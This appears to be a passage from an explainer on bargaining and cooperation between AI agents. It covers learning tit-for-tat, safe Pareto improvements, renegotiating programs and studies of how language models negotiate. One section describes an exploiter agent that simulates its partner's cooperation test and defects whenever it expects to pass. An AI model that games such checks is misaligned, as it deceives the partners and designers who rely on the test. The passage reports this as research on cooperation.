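The set W limits how much a flexible agent can lose. Player 1 never gets less than 2 points per round once the agents have settled, because it accepts only Bach and Stravinsky. In the game with payoffs (15, 10) and (1, 11), an agent that accepts only impartial rules would never give in to a demand for the second outcome. A designer can therefore make an agent flexible only among reasonable rules, though a partner can still exploit it within those bounds.

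### Agreeing on a rule beforehand

The designers could avoid the conflict by choosing a welfare function together before they train their agents. *Towards cooperation in learning games* (Clifton and Riché, 2020) proposes this for agents that continue to learn after deployment. Agents using its approach, learning tit-for-tat, also have to distinguish defectors from partners that are still learning to cooperate.

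A learning tit-for-tat agent trains a cooperative policy that maximises the agreed welfare function and a punishment policy that minimises its partner's reward. It also keeps two models of its partner, a cooperative one based on the assumption that the partner is learning to cooperate by the same method, and one that can fit any behaviour. After each episode of 20 steps, the agent tests how well each model fits the partner's recent actions. If the cooperative model fits clearly worse, the agent punishes its partner for one episode.

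In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins, these agents learned to cooperate with each other. They also punished a purely selfish learner, though this somewhat reduced their own payoffs. Clifton and Riché also built an exploiter that simulates the test and acts selfishly whenever it expects to pass. It cooperated in the long run, but it could gain an advantage early on. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, they let one designer choose the test's sensitivity while the other chose between an honest agent and an exploiter. Over 4,000 steps, the equilibrium payoffs were −1.23 for the first designer and −1.08 for the second.

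These results show that agents can enforce an agreement on a welfare function, but they don't show that designers can reach such an agreement. Both games have one obvious way to cooperate, and all the cooperative policies used the sum of the players' payoffs as the welfare function. Clifton and Riché leave open which function the designers should choose.

They also note that players would have a reason to misreport their rewards. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, player 2 could say that Stravinsky is worth 4 points to it instead of 2. The reported total for Stravinsky would then be 6, and the utilitarian rule would choose it over Bach.

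Still, a general rule may be easier to agree on than a single outcome. If designers expect their agents to play many games in different roles, a rule that puts them at a disadvantage in one game may benefit them in another. A rule is no easier to agree on if one side expects to be in the weaker position every time.

### Improving the outcome without agreeing on fairness

A player accepts the shared coin as a compromise only if it expects to do worse without it. Player 1 may expect to get its way and earn 4 points, in which case the coin gives it one point less on average. Player 2 may be just as confident that both will choose Stravinsky, in which case the coin gives it half a point less. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) add in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that players may also pretend to be confident to get a better deal.

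A safe Pareto improvement avoids this dispute. It is a change to the game that leaves every player at least as well off as before, however the original game would have turned out. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, illustrate the idea with two countries that claim the same oil-rich desert. Each appoints a delegate, who can demand the desert or yield it, with or without raising an army. If both raise armies, the payoffs are:

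| | Demand | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Yield** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

An unarmed country loses 5 points to an armed one, and a country always does better by raising an army. The delegates therefore arm, and if both demand the desert, they go to war.

Instead, both countries can tell their delegates to raise no army but to bargain as if each country would still lose 3 points if both demanded the desert. The delegates use the same payoff table as before, so they should make the same choices. But if both demand the desert, there is no war, and each country actually gets 1 point instead of −3. The other outcomes are unchanged. Each country's instruction takes effect only if the other gives the same one, because an unarmed country would otherwise be open to invasion.

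In the equilibrium where both delegates randomise, each demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out in one case in 16. The new instructions raise each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. But the countries don't need to know these probabilities, or agree on who deserves the desert, to see that neither can lose from the new instructions.

The argument assumes that the delegates never choose a strictly dominated option, and that they play two games alike if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends this reasoning to someone who must choose which game other people will play, without predicting which equilibrium they will reach.

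### Payments and bets

The desert example works because the delegates would never have chosen the unarmed options on their own, so the countries can repurpose them. Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky has no such options. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that players can often still find an improvement if they can pay each other. The players first choose tokens, which have no effect of their own. A binding agreement then determines what the players do and who pays whom for each combination of tokens.

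Applied to asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, their conditions allow this token game:

| | Token B | Token S |
|---|---|---|
| **Token B** | 4, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Token S** | 2, 0 | 3, 2 |

Player 1's new payoff is always half its old one plus 2, and player 2's payoffs are unchanged, so both players have the same incentives as before. For example, if both choose token S, they go to the Bach concert and player 1 gives player 2 one point. If the tokens differ, player 1 gets 2 points instead of 0.

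All the gains go to player 1. The payoffs for Bach can't change, because they already give the highest total. Player 2 gets 1 point for Bach, which is between its other two payoffs, 0 and 2. Rescaling player 2's payoffs while keeping the 1 fixed would raise one of the other two and lower the other. An improvement can therefore be safe for both players but benefit only one of them.

The token game also wastes 3 of the 5 available points after a mismatch. The players can't share these points without changing their incentives. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose that the players sell the wasted points to an outsider in advance. The players then always take the outcome with the highest total, use payments to give each player what they would have earned in the original game, and owe the buyer the rest. In this game the buyer receives 5 points after a mismatch, 1 if both choose Stravinsky and nothing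 if both choose Bach.

If the buyer expects the players to randomise as in the mixed equilibrium, the buyer expects a mismatch with probability 5/9 and each match with probability 2/9, which makes the claim worth 3 points. The players split the price equally, so their expected payoffs rise from 1.33 and 0.67 to 2.83 and 2.17. The total reaches 5, the highest possible. The scheme requires that the buyer can't influence the game, that the players make no other commitments before the sale, and that they don't learn the price until they have played. Otherwise, selling the claim could change how they play.

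Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games for each number of options per player from three to nine. Token games with payments produced improvements more often than earlier methods did, and the improvements were larger. But payments tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use, because payments let them shift gains between them.

### Choosing between improvements

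If several safe improvements exist, each player may insist on a different one. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives a partial answer for players who submit computer programs that can read each other's code. In its Scheduling Game, two assistants try to arrange a meeting. Agreeing on slot 1 gives payoffs of (3, 1), slot 2 gives (1, 3) and slot 3 gives (1, 1). If they name different slots, both get nothing.

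Each player gives its program a default demand and adds a renegotiation step:

1. The program works out what would happen if both players followed their defaults.
2. If the result is inefficient, it looks up the improvement that it is willing to accept.
3. If the partner's program proposes the same improvement, both carry it out. Otherwise, both follow their defaults.

Player 1 can therefore demand slot 1, player 2 can demand slot 2, and they still meet in slot 3. Neither has to lower its demand to avoid missing the meeting.

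DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player is willing to renegotiate at least as far as the point where every player gets the lowest payoff it could have in any efficient outcome. One assumption is that players do not expect a partner to punish them for being willing to renegotiate.

In the Scheduling Game, the guaranteed point is 1 for each player. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, it is 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2, which the players could reach through a shared lottery. Two agents can get no more than these amounts if each keeps to an equilibrium that leads to its own favourite outcome. Renegotiation can therefore raise the total payoff from a deadlock in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky from 0 to 3, but the players may get no further. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players in mixed-motive games can fail to do better than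 the guaranteed point even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

In the later *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni warns that players may demand more if they expect a failed negotiation to be less harmful. A player could protect itself by accepting an improvement only if its partner's demands are the same as they would have been without the improvement. But it would need to verify how the partner's program would have behaved in a situation that never arose. DiGiovanni also notes that one of the published algorithms can be exploited because it offers its fallback outcome unconditionally. He expects the repair to be simple but has not yet confirmed it formally.

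Few real agents can read each other's code. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) considers a less demanding arrangement, in which the players can verify commitments after the game.

### How language models bargain

Language models have habits in how much they demand, even though they usually have no explicit welfare function. In the Nash demand game, two players each name a share of a prize and receive it if the shares add up to no more than the whole. Affonso found that Anthropic's models demanded 32% to 41% on average. Two such demands rarely add up to more than the whole prize, but they leave 18% to 36% of it unclaimed. When models from different developers played each other, their average demands ranged from 32% to 51%.

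Some models default to equal shares. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) studied negotiations in which two agents needed resources for different projects and could both do better with unequal shares. The agents asked for identical amounts in 12.5% of rounds, and nearly half of those rounds ended in a suboptimal outcome. They often used equal division, which is easy to agree on, instead of finding out what each of them needed.

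Instructing agents to be fair can make agreement much more likely. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), agents representing self-driving and human-driven vehicles reached agreement in at least 99.3% of cases when both had fair objectives. The rate was much lower when both were aggressive, and in between when only one was fair. The experiment compares fairness with aggression, so it doesn't show what happens when one agent takes fairness to mean equal shares and the other takes it to mean the highest total.

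Agents that pursue only their own side's interest can miss deals that would help everyone. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had the model Qwen3-Next-80B play three representatives of different groups. One requested a plan, another chose which of four plans to put to a vote, and all three had to approve it. Two of the plans benefited every group, so a random choice would have picked one of them half the time. The proposer offered one in only 6 of 60 games, even though the first representative always requested one and despite a reminder that the offer needed three votes.

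When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, the number of offers that helped everyone rose to 31 of 60. The voters never saw these counts, but they approved all 37 offers that helped everyone. The other 83 offers each failed because the representative of the group that would have lost points voted against it. The problem therefore lay in choosing what to propose rather than in the voting.

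Tougher bargainers may also find models easy to exploit. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared how people, language models and agents that use statistical reasoning to maximise their gains played the same trading game. The statistical agents bargained hard and often rejected offers, people made concessions to be fair, and the language models accepted most offers. Total gains could look similar even when bargaining styles were very different.

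A high total can also hide a potential mismatch between models. Sinishaw and colleagues scored pairs of identical models on their joint payoff, so one model could get full marks in Battle of the Sexes by always choosing player 1's favourite, and another by always choosing player 2's. Each would coordinate perfectly with its own copies, but if the two were paired, both could choose their own favourite or both could choose the other player's, depending on which model played which role.
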